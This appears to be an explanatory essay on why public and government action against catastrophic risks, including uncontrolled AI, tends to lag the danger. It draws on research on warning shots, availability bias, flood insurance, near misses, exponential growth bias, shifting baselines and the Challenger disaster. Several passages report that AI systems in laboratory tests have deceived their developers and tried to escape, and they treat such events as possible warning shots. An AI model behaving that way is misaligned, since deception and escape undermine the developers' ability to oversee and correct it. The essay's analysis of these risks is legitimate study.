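# Why public action on catastrophic risks may come later than the risks themselves

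## What the lag is and how it is measured

Public action against a danger usually starts after the danger has begun to grow. With most dangers, people lose money or lives during the delay, and society then corrects its mistake. This is harder with catastrophic risks, such as a severe pandemic, a nuclear war or an AI system that its makers can no longer control, because the first failure may be too large to recover from. Some writers on these risks think that governments and the public will ignore such a danger until it is too late to prevent it, while others think that people will act forcefully once the danger is plain.

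Both camps give visible evidence a large role. According to *Warning Shots*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, institutions tend to respond "to shocks as opposed to forecasts alone". Its example is Sputnik, the satellite the Soviet Union launched in 1957. Before the launch, the average American knew that Soviet science was advancing but stayed complacent. By 1959, the annual budget of the US National Science Foundation had tripled. One example is weak evidence for a general rule, but it does show that people can know the facts for years before they take them seriously.

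Pessimists doubt that the shock will come in time, or that people will draw the right lesson from it. In laboratory tests, AI systems have already deceived their developers and tried to escape, and *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes the world's response as "a collective shrug". Optimists answer that people plan ahead, that governments tend to regulate frightening new technologies, and that AI is improving over years and in full view. Some add that forecasters habitually underestimate how hard people will work to avert a disaster they can see coming, an error called sleepwalk bias. The two sides disagree partly about whether recognisable signs will appear early enough and partly about whether people will do much about them. Someone who trusts the public to act on such signs can still be pessimistic if they expect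 none to appear.

### The terms

*Mobilisation* is sustained effort by the public and its institutions against a risk, through protest, votes, laws, money or changed behaviour. Worrying or grumbling alone does not count. For example, parents concerned about a dangerous road crossing mobilise when they petition the council, turn up at its meetings and vote for the candidate who promises traffic lights.

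*Blindsiding* happens when a catastrophe arrives before the public has had signs it could recognise. Carbon monoxide from a faulty boiler has no colour or smell, so a family without a detector can go to bed feeling safe. The definition specifies the public because the same event can blindside one group and not another; a heating engineer might have spotted the boiler's fault. Blindsiding was once the standard expectation in AI safety. *Preparing for a Warning Shot*, another Effective Altruism Forum post, describes an early view, associated with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, that matters would go from "seems fine" to "we lose" quite quickly. The post considers that view weaker now, partly because AI systems have turned out to be strong at some tasks and poor at others, which makes a visible but survivable failure more likely.

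A *warning sign* is any observation that should raise the estimated probability of a catastrophe, whether or not it does any harm. A damp patch on a bedroom ceiling is a warning sign of a failing roof, even if nobody notices it. A *warning shot* is a limited harmful or alarming event that could prompt action against a larger danger of the same kind. A small kitchen fire started by old wiring is a warning shot, whether the family then rewires the house or only repaints the wall.

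Not everyone uses "warning shot" this way. The EA Forum's *Warning shot*, an entry in the forum's topic guide, reserves the term for a global catastrophe that indirectly reduces existential risk (roughly, the risk of human extinction or permanent ruin) by making people more concerned about later catastrophes. This sets a very high bar and makes success part of the definition, so one cannot ask how often warning shots fail. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk*, a sceptical 2026 post, treats whether a warning shot will occur and whether it will lead to effective action as separate questions. The EA Forum entry notes that some writers use "warning shot" and "warning sign" as synonyms. People who agree about what has happened with AI can therefore still disagree about whether there have been any warning shots.

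*Takeoff* is the transition from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it. Its length (how long it takes) is easy to confuse with its shape (how evenly it proceeds). *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* describes Bostrom's classification by length, in which a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a fast one lasts minutes, hours or days, and a moderate one falls in between. Bostrom thought that a slow takeoff would give governments and other institutions time to react. The boundaries are loose, though, and the LessWrong wiki entry *AI takeoff* counts even a rise over months as "hard", or fast. To describe shape, the post *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* proposes the words "smooth" and "sharp". In a smooth takeoff, developers use AI to build better AI throughout, whereas in a sharp one they do so seriously only towards the end. A smooth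 takeoff could therefore be over sooner, so a policymaker who hears that takeoff will be gradual would be wrong to assume that there is plenty of time.

### From hazard to measures

Six things have to happen between the start of a danger and protection from it: the hazard grows, signs of it appear, individuals notice them, they learn that others are worried too, the issue reaches government, and measures take effect.

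An imaginary earth dam above a town illustrates the sequence. Water begins to wash soil out from inside the dam, where nobody can see it. Later, a wet patch appears on the outer slope. Dog walkers notice it and feel uneasy, but each sees the others stroll past and says nothing. Eventually two of them talk, then a dozen, and someone writes to the council. The council sends an engineer, who recommends lowering the reservoir, and the water takes weeks to drain. Every step adds to the delay, so a council that votes within a day gains the town little if the walkers have kept quiet all summer.

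Real cases can skip steps. If the town employs a dam inspector, the inspector may report the sign directly to the authorities without any member of the public having worried. Signs also don't have to grow at the same rate as the hazard. The wet patch may stay the same size while the hole behind it widens. The If Anyone Builds It website makes a similar point about AI, that a system a tenth of the way to superintelligence (AI far more able than any human) does not destroy a tenth of the planet.

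The terms *common knowledge* and *fire alarm* help describe the fourth step, in which people find out about each other's worry. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Yudkowsky observed that smoke coming from under a door is better evidence of fire than a ringing alarm, since most alarms are false. Yet people hesitate when they see the smoke and walk out when they hear the alarm. He explained that the alarm creates common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows there may be a fire, everyone knows that the others know, and so on, so nobody risks looking foolish by leaving. In the wider sense, a fire alarm is a signal that makes it common knowledge that acting on a danger is due and socially acceptable. As Grace (2021) reads him, Yudkowsky was predicting that no future development in AI would do this for artificial general intelligence, or AI with the broad abilities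 of a human being. This is narrower than predicting that people will be blindsided, because there could be plenty of evidence of the danger without such a signal.

### Lead time and response time

*Lead time* is the period from the first recognisable sign of a danger to the last moment at which action can prevent the disaster. *Response time* is how long a society needs to recognise the danger, decide what to do and carry it out. A response can come in time only if lead time is longer than response time.

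For the dam, lead time starts with the wet patch and ends when lowering the water could no longer save the structure. The dam may well still be standing then and look no different. People tend to measure the time left by the date of the disaster, but the time in which they could prevent it may have run out much earlier. Blindsiding is the case in which there is no lead time. In all other cases, the outcome depends on both the lag and the lead time, so a slow government can cope with a hazard that develops slowly enough, and even a quick one can act too late if the hazard develops faster.

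Neither quantity is fixed, and they affect each other. In *Risk Awareness Moments (Rams)*, Oliver Guest, then writing for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, defines a risk awareness moment as the point after which concern about extreme AI risks is high enough to make extreme countermeasures "possible, though not inevitable". He suggests that the most likely triggers include AI that looks very powerful and AI that has already caused a disaster short of an existential one. By the time such systems exist, systems that could cause an existential catastrophe may not be far behind. If so, the most convincing signs tend to come when the least lead time remains. This is a conjecture, and it would fail if an alarming and unmistakable event happened while systems were still fairly weak.

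A warning shot can also delay the response it is meant to prompt. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* lists being "timely" among its criteria for a useful one, meaning that the event happens while prevention is still possible, and describes a hypothetical pandemic created with the help of AI. Governments would be busy with the sick and the dead, while AI development might continue at much the same pace. Preparation can shorten the delay. If officials already have a workable policy, and well-placed people are ready to argue for it, they can save the months it would take to develop one.

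The condition is also only a minimum, because a society can respond in time with measures that do not work. Guest gives reasons why people who fully understand a risk might still fail to act adequately. Adequate measures may be too hard to put in place quickly. Some people may decide the benefits of the technology are worth the danger. Countries that would all gain from an agreement may not trust each other to keep it.

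### Concern, salience and action

Arguments about whether the public has begun to take a risk seriously often go wrong because the two sides cite different measurements. *Concern* is how worried people say they are when pollsters ask about the risk. *Salience* is how high they rank it among other problems. *Action* is what they or their governments do about it.

Concern about AI is high. In an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 64% of Americans said that AI was developing too fast, 27% that the pace was about right and 8% that it was too slow, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). About eight in ten called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. This last figure doesn't show how people rank that goal against others, because they could call as many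 goals important as they liked, and most said the same about economic growth and limiting environmental harm.

To measure salience, a pollster has to ask people to weigh problems against one another. Researchers at the Seismic Foundation, which studies public attitudes to AI, did this in June 2025 with about 2,000 people in each of five countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland). *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that respondents placed AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment, even though around 60% of people in various polls said they were concerned about losing control of it. The researchers want more public pressure on AI companies and governments, so they have a stake in the subject, though a finding of low interest is not flattering to campaigners.

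Those rankings may already be out of date. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports from exit polls that AI data centres were a major factor for more than half of voters in the November midterms, though not the most crucial issue. That makes AI much more salient than it was in the 2025 survey. But earlier CBS polling had traced much of the scepticism about data centres to their effects on the environment and local resources, and a voter can object to a nearby data centre without having any view about human extinction.

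Neither public concern about a risk nor its salience automatically leads to action. Trippenbach and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that three years of prominent warnings about extinction had produced no mass mobilisation. Governments can also act on a risk that hardly anyone ranks highly, since officials, companies and interest groups tend to settle policy among themselves when most voters pay little attention. For the same reason, a government may leave alone a risk that nearly everyone says they fear.

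### When to start the clock

The lag in public action can be measured from the first evidence of the danger, from the time when most experts agreed about it, or from the first serious harm. The choice of starting point can change whether a society is judged to have acted late. Suppose a town lowers its reservoir a year after a wet patch appears on its dam, a month after engineers agree on the cause, and before any water escapes. Two residents who agree on all these dates could still disagree about the council, with one calling it negligent because it took a year and the other calling it prompt because it acted within a month of the engineers' agreement.

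The length of the lag for AI also depends on where the count starts. The If Anyone Builds It website counts from the first evidence. It says that around 2010 people would claim that the world would surely take notice if an AI were ever seen lying to its creators or trying to escape. Laboratories have since seen both, so by this count the response is overdue. Another possible starting point is expert agreement, but Trippenbach and colleagues cite surveys in which both experts and the public considered catastrophic outcomes from AI unlikely. If experts still hold that view, the lag has not begun by this measure. Someone who counts from the first mass-casualty disaster caused by AI can say that there has been none, and that voters and politicians are already arguing about the technology.

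Each starting point has a weakness. The first evidence is often easy to identify only in hindsight, and a fair count would have to include similar signs that turned out to be false alarms. Expert agreement can lag behind the evidence for unrelated reasons. The If Anyone Builds It website predicts that there will never be a consensus on what any single AI incident means, because developers have an incentive to play it down, even to themselves. Harm is the easiest of the three to date, but it is of little use for a danger whose serious damage comes all at once, because by then there is no lead time left.

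## Why dangers outside experience are discounted

Before people can act on a danger, they have to judge how likely it is. They can judge a familiar danger, such as a house fire, from cases they have seen or heard about. They have much less to go on when a danger has never struck them or anyone they know, and they often underestimate its likelihood.

### Judging by examples

In 1973, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the *availability heuristic*, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. This often works because common events leave more examples in memory than rare ones. It misleads when an event is memorable for some other reason, or when a real danger has left no examples. Someone who has just heard about a burglary in the next street may double-lock the door for a month, although the chance of a break-in has hardly changed.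 The same person may give no thought to a gas leak because they have never known anyone who had one.

Fiction can supply examples where history has none, but people may not treat them as evidence. Trippenbach and colleagues point out that films such as *The Terminator* have given the public a picture of machines out of control, but they worry that the same films lead people to group an AI takeover with superhero villains. The films may therefore make the danger seem less real, even though they bring it easily to mind.

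### Learning the odds from experience

People who judge rare events only by what they have lived through will usually underestimate them, even with a perfect memory. Suppose a disaster has a 1% chance of striking a town each year, independent of other years. The chance of 20 years without the disaster is 0.99^20, or about 82%. In roughly four out of five such towns, a resident of 20 years who estimated the risk by counting disasters would therefore put it at zero. In the rest, the disaster has struck at least once, and the same method would give a yearly risk of 5% or more, which is much too high.

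The quiet years are also weaker evidence of safety than they seem. If the true risk were only 0.1% a year, the chance of 20 quiet years would be about 98%. That makes a quiet record only 1.2 times as likely in the safer town as in the more dangerous one, so it barely helps residents tell which town they live in. Asking the neighbours does not help, because they have lived through the same 20 years. To learn more, the residents would need older records or news from other towns. There are no such reports of a danger that has never struck anywhere, and an event that killed everyone would leave nobody to remember it.

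In experiments, people who learn the odds by sampling tend to neglect rare outcomes. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), gave 100 students at the Technion, an Israeli university, choices between pairs of gambles. Half read a description of the odds. The other half saw two unlabelled buttons on a screen, one for each gamble, and each press showed one outcome. They could press each button as often as they liked before choosing which gamble to play for real money.

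One of the choices resembled buying insurance. Students could accept a certain loss of 3 points or take a 10% chance of losing 32. The gamble was slightly worse on average, since 10% of 32 is 3.2. The certain loss was chosen by 64% of the students who read the odds, but by only 28% of those who had pressed the buttons. The button-pressers typically made about 15 presses per problem, divided between the two buttons. Across all the problems, 78% of them saw the rare outcome less often than its true probability predicted.

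Researchers have replicated this finding many times. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) pooled more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people. It found that people who read the odds chose differently from people who learned them by sampling outcomes. The difference was robust, though its size depended on the kind of choice, and small samples were its largest cause.

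Researchers agree less about whether small samples are the whole explanation. The psychologists Craig Fox and Liat Hadar argued that people were responding sensibly to unrepresentative samples. *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* (Barron and Ursino, 2013) disputes this. The meta-analysis supports Barron and Ursino, because some of the difference remained when the samples matched the true odds. If they are right, more complete experience would reduce the neglect of rare events but not remove it.

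These gambles were for pennies, and Hertwig and colleagues counted anything with a probability of 20% or less as rare. Catastrophes are far rarer, so even more people will never have experienced one. Publishing an estimate of the risk may not correct for this. The students who read the odds gave rare outcomes more weight than they deserved, but they had no reason to doubt the figures on their screens. A member of the public who hears an estimate of the risk from AI has to decide whether to believe it, and may hear a very different one the next day.

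### Flood insurance

Flooding shows what people do when good records are available. Homeowners in the United States can look up detailed flood-risk maps, and most communities have decades of flood history. Ordinary home insurance does not cover floods, so homeowners decide each year whether to buy a separate policy. The federal government sets the price and does not raise it for a community that has just flooded. If homeowners relied on the long record, one more flood should make little difference to how many of them buy a policy.

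Gallagher (2014), in *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, found that more people buy flood insurance after a flood, but that the increase is temporary. He compared the number of policies per person in each flooded community with the number in the year before the flood, allowing for statewide trends. The number peaked the year after the flood, at 9% above its earlier level. The increase then shrank, and after nine years Gallagher could no longer distinguish it from zero. When a second flood hit the same community, the number of policies rose and fell again.

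Television had an effect too. In communities that had stayed dry but shared a local television market with a flooded one, purchases rose by about a third as much. Homeowners there reacted just as strongly when the flooded community had a very different flood history from their own, and in much the same way however far they lived from the flooding within the television market. They seem to have been responding to vivid examples more than carefully revising their estimates of the odds.

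Gallagher offers two explanations for the decline. Residents may forget the flood, or they may move away and be replaced by newcomers who don't know about it. The decline was faster in growing communities, which suggests that newcomers matter, but communities in counties with many new arrivals did not show the larger jump expected under this explanation. Either way, a community can lose its knowledge of a flood even though the maps still show the risk. In an article for the London School of Economics, Gallagher contrasts this with people's response to a cluster of cancer cases within three years. People seem to make better use of evidence when it arrives close together.

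A study of Georgia between 1978 and 2010, *What Drives Households to Buy Flood Insurance* (2014), also found that recent floods raise purchases for only a short time. It used records from the same federal programme, so it is not a fully independent test. Homeowners who let a policy lapse have not necessarily misjudged the risk, because most premiums were 30% to 40% above the expected cost of damage. But high premiums cannot explain why people would buy insurance just after a flood and drop it a few years later, when neither the price nor the risk had changed much.

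### Near misses

A *near miss* is an event that could have been a disaster but, by luck, was not, such as a hurricane that turns back out to sea hours before it would have hit a town. People can feel safer after a near miss than they did before it, even though it gives them a chance to learn about the danger without suffering the harm.

The management researchers Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley argued in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008) that organisations learn from obvious failures but tend to treat near misses as successes. In experiments reported in *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* (2011), they and Matthew Cronin asked people to imagine deciding whether to buy flood insurance or whether to evacuate before a hurricane. People who learned that earlier storms had passed without harm were less inclined to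 protect themselves.

The effect of a near miss depends on how people interpret it. Suppose a storm brings a tree down in the narrow gap between two houses. One owner concludes that the house can withstand storms, while the other keeps thinking that the tree landed a metre from the bedroom. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) tested these reactions with scenarios including a household facing a hurricane and an oil rig in the path of a storm. People who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not happen took more risks afterwards, and people who saw it as a disaster that almost happened took more precautions.

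Harmless near misses may make people complacent by making them more optimistic. In a later experiment, reported in *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making*, Dillon and Tinsley (2015) told one group about a past near miss that had left no damage and another about one with a conspicuous bad detail. A third group heard about no near miss. The first group was the least likely to take protective measures. Its members had not become more willing to take risks in general, but they felt more optimistic, which accounted for at least part of the difference.

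The effect has appeared in several experiments, but they come from one small group of researchers and rely largely on imagined decisions. Evidence from a real evacuation is less clear. In 1996, Hurricane Bertha threatened South Carolina but struck North Carolina, and Hurricane Fran followed later that year. According to an article in Crisis Response Journal, Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter examined whether the unnecessary evacuations for Bertha had made South Carolinians ignore the next warning, and found that the false alarm played only a minor role in people's decisions about Fran.

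Still, the experiments give a reason to doubt that a warning shot will alarm people just because it was dangerous. When an AI system deceives its developers in a laboratory and nobody is hurt, some people may see a narrow escape and others proof that the safeguards work. Who is right depends on why no harm followed and whether the same protection would hold against a more capable system.

### Dangers that double

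Experience is an even poorer guide when a danger grows exponentially, multiplying by the same factor in each period. *Mathematical modelling of exponential growth as a rich learning environment*, a paper on teaching, gives the example of algae that double in area every day and cover a whole pond after 60 days. Many people are surprised that the pond is not half covered until day 59. The algae cover about a tenth of 1% of the water on day 50 and about 3% on day 55. Someone who walked past every day for the first seven weeks would have seen almost no algae.

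If clearing the algae takes two weeks, the work has to begin by day 46 to finish before the pond would be full. On that day the algae cover less than a hundredth of 1% of the surface, and a person who asks for an expensive clean-up will probably look foolish.

*Exponential growth bias* is the tendency to underestimate exponential growth, usually by imagining that a quantity rises by the same amount in each period. Psychologists have documented it since the 1970s. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports three online studies that tested for the bias in American participants. The studies ran in the second half of March 2020, when US COVID-19 cases were doubling about every three days.

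In the first study, people guessed the number of coronavirus cases on each of the previous five days. Their average guesses rose in nearly a straight line. They overestimated cases for the first three days but missed how quickly the outbreak was getting worse. Their guesses for the last two days were too low, and they underestimated the growth over the period by 45.7%. Conservatives underestimated the growth more than liberals did.

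The second study tested a simple correction. Before making their guesses, half the participants read a warning that many people wrongly imagine steady growth, along with the fact that cases were doubling every three days. Their guesses curved upwards more than those of people who read no warning, and they supported social distancing more (P = 0.019; if the warning had no effect, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time).

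In the third study, participants learned the current number of cases and the doubling time, then estimated the number of cases 15 days later. The correct answer was 32 times the current number, because cases would double five times. One group gave only a final estimate, while the other first wrote down an estimate for every third day. The second group's final estimates were 173% higher on average, and it gave more support to distancing and a lockdown (P = 0.024). Both groups had the same facts, so the difference came from working through what those facts implied.

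The bias is well established. Earlier researchers had found it even in people who were paid for accurate answers and in people with good mathematical training. *What Makes Young People Think Positively About Social Distancing* reports that 39% of young people surveyed in Germany in 2020 strongly underestimated the number of cases in a growth example. The success of the correction was more surprising, because most previous attempts to remove the bias had failed. Lammers and colleagues suggest that their participants were readier to learn because the virus was already in the news and threatened them personally. If so, the correction would work less well for dangers still outside people's experience, which lack those advantages. The P-values also don't measure how large the change in support was, and the researchers recorded what people said they favoured, not whether they stayed at home.

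### Extinction or jobs

Trippenbach and colleagues argue in a November 2025 paper that if people discount what they cannot picture or connect to their own lives, warnings about human extinction may be a poor way to win support for controlling AI. They think campaigners would do better to talk about harms people already recognise, such as lost jobs and chatbots that damage children.

Trippenbach and colleagues give three psychological reasons why people may discount the dangers of AI. The first is that reminders of death make people defensive, so they reject the message. The second is exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate exponential growth, which may make a forecast of rapidly accelerating AI seem far-fetched. The third is that people engage more with information they can connect to their own lives, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge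 that they inferred these reasons from research on other subjects and have no direct experimental evidence that these mechanisms shape responses to AI.

Their main new evidence is an October 2025 test of 18 messages, three on each of six themes, with 1,063 Americans. Each respondent saw four messages at a time and picked the most and least compelling, repeating this 15 times with different sets. Messages about jobs scored highest, those about children also did well, and those about existential risk came last. Existential risk ranked low across most groups, although 18- to 24-year-olds placed it fourth out of six.

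The paper also uses internet search data. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low despite prominent warnings from scientists and industry leaders. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on young people who had killed themselves after conversations with chatbots. The paper interprets this as a sign that one concrete tragedy can interest people in regulation when years of general warnings have not. It also notes that search figures are volatile and may not predict lasting political activity.

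Several details fit the theory less well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, ahead of those about inequality and mental health, even though few Americans have any personal experience of such weapons. The paper suggests that international tensions at the time may have helped. Each theme had only three messages, so one badly chosen sentence could lower a whole theme's score, as happened with mental health. In focus groups, people who worried about their jobs rarely thought of political action and tended to see retraining as their own responsibility. A message that does best in the comparison may therefore still not lead people to protest.

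The history of nuclear weapons poses another difficulty. *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, helped draw public attention to a danger that threatened whole societies. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that this danger was not really outside experience, because atomic bombs had already destroyed two cities and millions of people still remembered the bombing of the Second World War. This is plausible, but it implies that a frightening message about a catastrophe can work when people have something to compare the catastrophe with. Campaigners might then look for better comparisons for AI before giving up on the subject.

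The authors want more public pressure, which gives them a reason to look for effective messages. But they also have a professional interest in concluding that the cause needs better communication, since two of them work at the Seismic Foundation, one at the communications agency Blue State and one at the Centre for Future Generations, a policy think tank. There are other possible reasons why three years of warnings have not produced a mass movement. People may have found the warnings unconvincing, or they may have been waiting for AI to do something visibly dangerous.

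A fairer test would randomly assign people to different messages and count how many signed a petition, gave money or were still active a year later. If the extinction message did as well as the one about jobs, the paper's case would be much weaker. Its strategy also depends on rules adopted because of everyday harms going on to protect against catastrophic ones. Compulsory safety testing and independent audits might do that. Age limits on chatbots probably would not, and the paper warns that campaigns could stall there. If concern about jobs and children mobilised the public but won only narrow measures like age limits, the strategy would have failed to protect against catastrophes even though the paper was right about what motivates people.

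## Why gradual change raises little alarm

Some dangers are visible every day but grow so slowly that each day looks much like the one before. People often compare the public's response to the story of a frog that would leap out of hot water but stays in a pan that warms gradually until it boils. Real frogs don't do this, and *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception* (Moore, Obradovich and colleagues, 2019) calls the story an "apocryphal metaphor". The paper also provides some of the best evidence that people respond to gradual change in a similar way.

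### Shifting baselines

People judge whether conditions are normal by comparing them with those they remember. A *shifting baseline* is the drift of that standard towards recent conditions. The fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described the problem in 1995 and was particularly concerned about its effect on the targets fisheries managers set.

Suppose the catch in a bay falls by a fifth in each generation. A woman starts fishing when a good day brings in 100 fish, her daughter when it brings in 80, and her granddaughter when it brings in 64. When the catch falls to 51, the granddaughter thinks the bay has lost a fifth of its fish, but it has lost about half since her grandmother started. If she campaigns to restore the bay to how it was when she was young, she will aim for 64 fish a day.

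Jones, Turvey and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating the implications of shifting baseline syndrome on conservation*, found signs of this drift but noted that there had been little empirical evidence for it until then. Earlier case studies had suggested that the drift may not occur in professional management, according to *Is there evidence of shifting baseline syndrome*, a study of people who manage and monitor bird species. One possible reason is that managers can check their memories against old counts.

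### Tweets about the weather

In the fishing example, the baseline moves because young people replace old ones, but it can move much faster if the same people forget. To find out how fast, Moore and colleagues collected 2.18 billion tweets posted in the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016, and picked out those containing weather words. They compared the temperature in each county and week with the average for the same place and time of year in 1981–1990. Some places had warmed considerably since then, while others had changed little or cooled, so the researchers could compare reactions to the same temperature where it was new and where it had become common.

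People tweeted more about the weather when it was unusual for the place and season, but this effect faded when the same weather recurred year after year. During cold parts of the year, a week 3 °C colder than the 1980s average drew extra comment at first, but no longer did in counties that had experienced such cold for more than five years in a row. Comment on hot, humid weather faded even faster, although that estimate is less precise. People seemed to base their idea of normal on the weather of two to eight years earlier, especially two to four years earlier.

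People might have stopped commenting on the weather because they had adapted, for instance by buying air conditioners. To check, Moore and colleagues measured the mood of tweets that did not mention the weather. Extreme temperatures made these tweets more negative, even after five to ten years of exposure. People seem to have stopped finding the weather remarkable even though it still made them unhappy.

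The researchers then applied this moving standard to climate projections for a high-emissions future. By the end of the century, average US temperatures would be far above those of 1981–2010. But they would be only slightly above what people had recently become used to, and in about 26% of years the weather would seem cooler than expected.

Tweets show what people think is worth mentioning, which may differ from what worries them. The researchers also inferred the five-year adjustment by comparing places with different histories, rather than by following the same people for years. The finding applies to average temperatures, and Moore and colleagues suggest that people may get used to floods, storms and wildfires less easily.

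### Why the gap stops growing

A calculation invented for illustration shows how a moving standard can hide a large change. Suppose conditions worsen at a steady rate of *g* a year, and people regard the conditions of τ years ago as normal. After *t* years, conditions have moved by *g* × *t*, while the norm has moved by *g* × (*t* − τ). The gap that people feel is the difference, *g* × τ. It doesn't depend on *t*, so it is the same after 20 years as after 100.

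If temperatures rise by 0.02 °C a year and people's sense of normal is five years out of date, they feel a gap of 0.1 °C between normal and current temperatures. After 50 years the temperature has risen by 1 °C, but people still feel a gap of only 0.1 °C. If their sense of normal instead moves a fifth of the way towards current temperatures each year, the gap grows for a while and then also levels off at 0.1 °C.

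The felt gap therefore depends on how fast conditions are changing, not on how far they have changed. It would double if warming became twice as fast, and it would disappear within about five years if warming stopped, even though the climate would stay just as hot. A gap of 0.1 °C is also easy to miss among normal variation from year to year.

Exponential growth gives a different result. Suppose a quantity doubles every year and people's norm is one year out of date. The quantity will always be twice what they are used to, but the absolute gap will keep growing. When the quantity is 2 and the norm is 1, the gap is 1. Ten years later, the quantity is 2,048 and the norm is 1,024, so the gap is 1,024. In general, if the quantity grows at a continuous rate *r* and the norm lags behind it by a time τ, the ratio of the quantity to the norm stays at e^(*r*τ), while the difference between them grows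 at rate *r*.

Whether people become more alarmed then depends on whether they notice differences or ratios. A tenant may shrug when a £5 subscription goes up to £10, but will start looking for another flat when the rent goes from £1,000 to £2,000. Both prices double, but the tenant can compare each increase with a budget. People have nothing similar to compare an AI system's abilities with. If they judge each new system mainly against the last one, they may see steady progress even as the absolute steps get larger.

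### Did the lake freeze?

People may also miss a gradual trend because of how it is presented. In *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2025), Liu, Snell and colleagues tested whether showing the same trend as yes-or-no records makes it look larger.

In the first experiment, 799 Americans read about a fictional town known for cold winters and skating on its lake. Half saw a graph of the town's average winter temperature from 1939 to 2019. The others saw a graph showing only whether the lake had frozen over each winter. The researchers had generated the graphs in pairs, so that the trend was equally strong in both. On a scale from 1 to 10, people who saw the lake graph rated the effect of climate change on the town at 7.5 on average, compared with 6.6 for those who saw temperatures. The lake group also thought the temperature had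 changed more, although they had not seen any temperatures.

Liu and colleagues suspected that the lake graphs gave a false impression of a sudden break. In a second experiment, they asked 398 people whether they saw a point where the pattern changed markedly. Of those shown lake graphs, 73% said yes, compared with 56% of those shown temperature graphs. The researchers had built the data to change at a constant rate, so neither kind of graph had such a point. People who thought they saw one also rated the effect of climate change higher.

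A statistical model that calculated the most probable date of a break produced a similar error. Temperatures vary from year to year, so the model could attribute much of a slow rise to this ordinary variation. A lake either freezes or does not, so as frozen winters gradually become rarer, the record looks more like a switch from one state to another. When the researchers made the model assume much less random variation in the temperatures than there really was, it found sharper breaks in the temperature record too.

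Another, simpler explanation is that people feel sad about a lake they can no longer skate on. The researchers tested this by giving the same yes-or-no data more neutral labels, "Above 29°F" and "Below 29°F". The wording made some difference when the trend was unclear but little when it was clear, so emotion seems to explain only part of the result.

The effect also appeared with records from real lakes, where the ratings were 7.76 for freezing and 6.71 for temperature. But Liu and colleagues chose the five lakes with the strongest trends, so a typical lake might make less of an impression. A difference of about one point on a ten-point scale in a two-minute online task doesn't show that anyone would support a costly policy. Participants also saw 80 years of data at once, while someone who lives beside the lake sees one winter at a time and might become as used to open water as the Twitter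 users did to unusual temperatures.

Liu and colleagues recommend defining a clear threshold for unacceptable conditions. People could then ask a yes-or-no question about whether conditions had reached it. The threshold would help most if people agreed on it in advance and did not move it when conditions reached it.

### Getting used to damage

Experts with detailed records can let their standards drift too. The sociologist Diane Vaughan calls this the *normalisation of deviance*, in which an organisation comes to accept departures from its own standards as normal. She developed the idea by studying the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. On earlier flights, hot gas had eroded the O-rings that sealed the joints of the booster rockets. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, engineers added heat-resistant putty, and because the shuttle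 kept returning safely, NASA began to see the problem as an acceptable risk.

Vaughan explains in *System Effects* why years of damage did not cause more alarm. After a flight with erosion, the next often had less or none, which convinced engineers that they had fixed the fault. When they saw damage outside the range they had learned to accept, the circumstances seemed too unusual to happen again. Eventually erosion became so common that they took it as a sign the machine was behaving as predicted. They counted each safe return as a success, though it was in effect a near miss.

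"No one was playing 'Russian roulette'", Vaughan writes of the engineers in a passage that Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* quotes. NASA stopped flights to repair faults that were clearly dangerous, such as a cracked fuel duct. Erosion was more ambiguous, and a tight schedule left little time to thoroughly investigate a problem that the shuttle seemed to tolerate. Senior reviewers also relied on the project engineers for information. Once the engineers had judged an anomaly safe, their conclusion became part of the evidence for the next decision.

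In 2003 NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, after a piece of foam struck it. Foam had been coming loose for years. A few days after the accident, the programme manager held up a piece and said he doubted that foam was the cause. "We were comfortable with it," he said.

These cases are good evidence that trained people can see a warning sign many times and become less worried by it. They are weaker evidence about how often this ends badly, because investigators look hardest at anomalies that came before a disaster. Every shuttle mission had anomalies in many parts, and most of them did not lead to a disaster. To estimate how dangerous it is to tolerate such faults, researchers would also have to count the ones that stayed harmless.

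### Creeping crises

Governments can treat a growing danger in much the same way, dealing with one incident at a time. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard, 2020) calls such a danger a *creeping crisis* and defines it as a threat to widely shared values or life-sustaining systems that develops over time and across places, is foreshadowed by smaller events, receives varying amounts of attention, and does not get an adequate response from the authorities.

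One of their examples is organised crime in the Netherlands. Experts had warned for years that Dutch gangs had a major role in the drug trade and were becoming more violent. Politicians did not make it a priority, even after several public killings. In September 2019, an assassin shot dead a lawyer, Derk Wiersum, outside his home in Amsterdam. Wiersum had been representing a witness against a gang leader. The next day, politicians said they were shocked and called for a coordinated response.

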